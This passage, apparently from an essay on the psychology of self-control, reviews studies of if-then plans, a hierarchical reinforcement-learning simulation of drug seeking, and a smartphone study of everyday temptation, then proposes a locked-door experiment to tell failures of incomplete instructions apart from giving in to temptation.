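Dill and Holton cite an analysis of 94 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, in which plans of the form "if I meet this situation, I will do that" improved people's success by a medium to large amount compared with a bare intention. They attribute this to a new habit that competes with the old one. Bermúdez argues that automatic processes can carry out and monitor a detailed intention more easily. The plans also help people stop smoking and eat better, but craving and habit usually occur together in these cases, so the plans' success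 doesn't show whether they prevented lapses caused by craving or by habit.

In Bermúdez's account, the hierarchy is separate from the temptation. The lower levels that direct Tom's attention serve his decision to save, and his desire for the wine is an obstacle they have to deal with. A person's workers could therefore carry out the manager's goals even while the doer acts against the planner's.

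*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026) questions whether reinforcement learning can explain how people stick to a decision. Suppose someone has to do an unpleasant job by Friday and can put it off each day. A person can decide in advance to do it early and then follow through, but a learner that compares rewards afresh at every step has no lasting intention to follow. The objection is weaker against a manager that must keep one subgoal for many steps, but such a manager still differs from a person, who can reconsider at any moment.

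### Temptation inside a hierarchy

In *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Palod, Baths and colleagues (2025) simulated a hierarchy whose lower levels develop preferences that the top level lacks. Their program chooses between food worth 15 points and a drug worth 15 points that always brings a punishment of 10. It has three levels, and each of the lower ones learns values from the level above.

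To imitate the direct effect of drugs on dopamine, the simulation adds 3 points to the learning signal whenever the program chooses the drug. This bonus accumulates down the hierarchy, so without discounting, each level's estimate of the drug's value settles about 3 points above the estimate one level higher. The estimates for food are the same at every level. The program therefore chose the drug more often when a lower level was in control. Reducing the discount factor from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.6 increased drug seeking at every level.

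This system learns as a manager–worker hierarchy does, but it fails in the way the planner–doer model describes, because the drug changes what the lower levels value without any command from the higher levels. It could also explain why addicts pursue a drug they say they don't value much. But Palod and colleagues haven't yet compared its choices with those of real people.

Evidence from daily life suggests that the doer has more influence than the planner on whether people give in to desires. In *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, Dück, Overmeyer and colleagues (2026) gave 236 people a two-stage task similar to Dezfouli and Balleine's and measured how far they planned ahead. For a week, participants also received eight phone prompts a day asking about their desires. About 40% of the desires they reported conflicted with a personal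 goal, and they gave in to 56% of those. The strength of the desire and of the conflict predicted whether people acted on the desire. Planning ahead in the task, whether measured from choices or from brain activity, did not by itself predict whether they gave in.

However, the phone questions covered only desires. A driver who turned towards the office by mistake would have had no desire to report, so the method could hardly detect a lapse of execution. The planning score also doesn't distinguish between flat and hierarchical control. Dück and colleagues found that people with a stronger brain signal of planning acted on fewer or more of their desires, depending on how compulsive and impulsive they were. But most of those desires didn't conflict with a goal, and among those that did, neither the brain measures nor these traits made a significant difference.

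Compulsions may not fit neatly into either category. *Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity* (2026) found that compulsive behaviours in daily life were associated with urges far more than with anxiety or obsessive thoughts. Some researchers explain compulsions as habits accompanied by an irresistible urge. Habits as Dill and Holton describe them involve no urge, so a compulsion of this kind would combine a habit's automatic trigger with a craving's force.

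### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave people a subgoal that they could meet while missing its purpose, which is the worker's central failure. Solway's participants planned through the crossroads, but passing it always helped them. Dezfouli and Balleine's players had no temptation to resist, and Dück and colleagues measured temptation without looking for subgoals or sequences. None of the studies fitted both a manager–worker model and a planner–doer model to the same person's lapses.

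A version of the locked-door task could test whether incomplete instructions and temptation cause distinct failures. Players would earn a little for reaching the door and much more, some days later, for opening it. Some would be told only "go to the door", and others "go to the door with the key". Half of each group would also have to give up something enjoyable on the spot to fetch the key. If the two failures are distinct, the fuller instruction should nearly eliminate mistakes among players who have nothing to give up, but some players who must make the sacrifice would still leave the key behind, even though they know what it is for.
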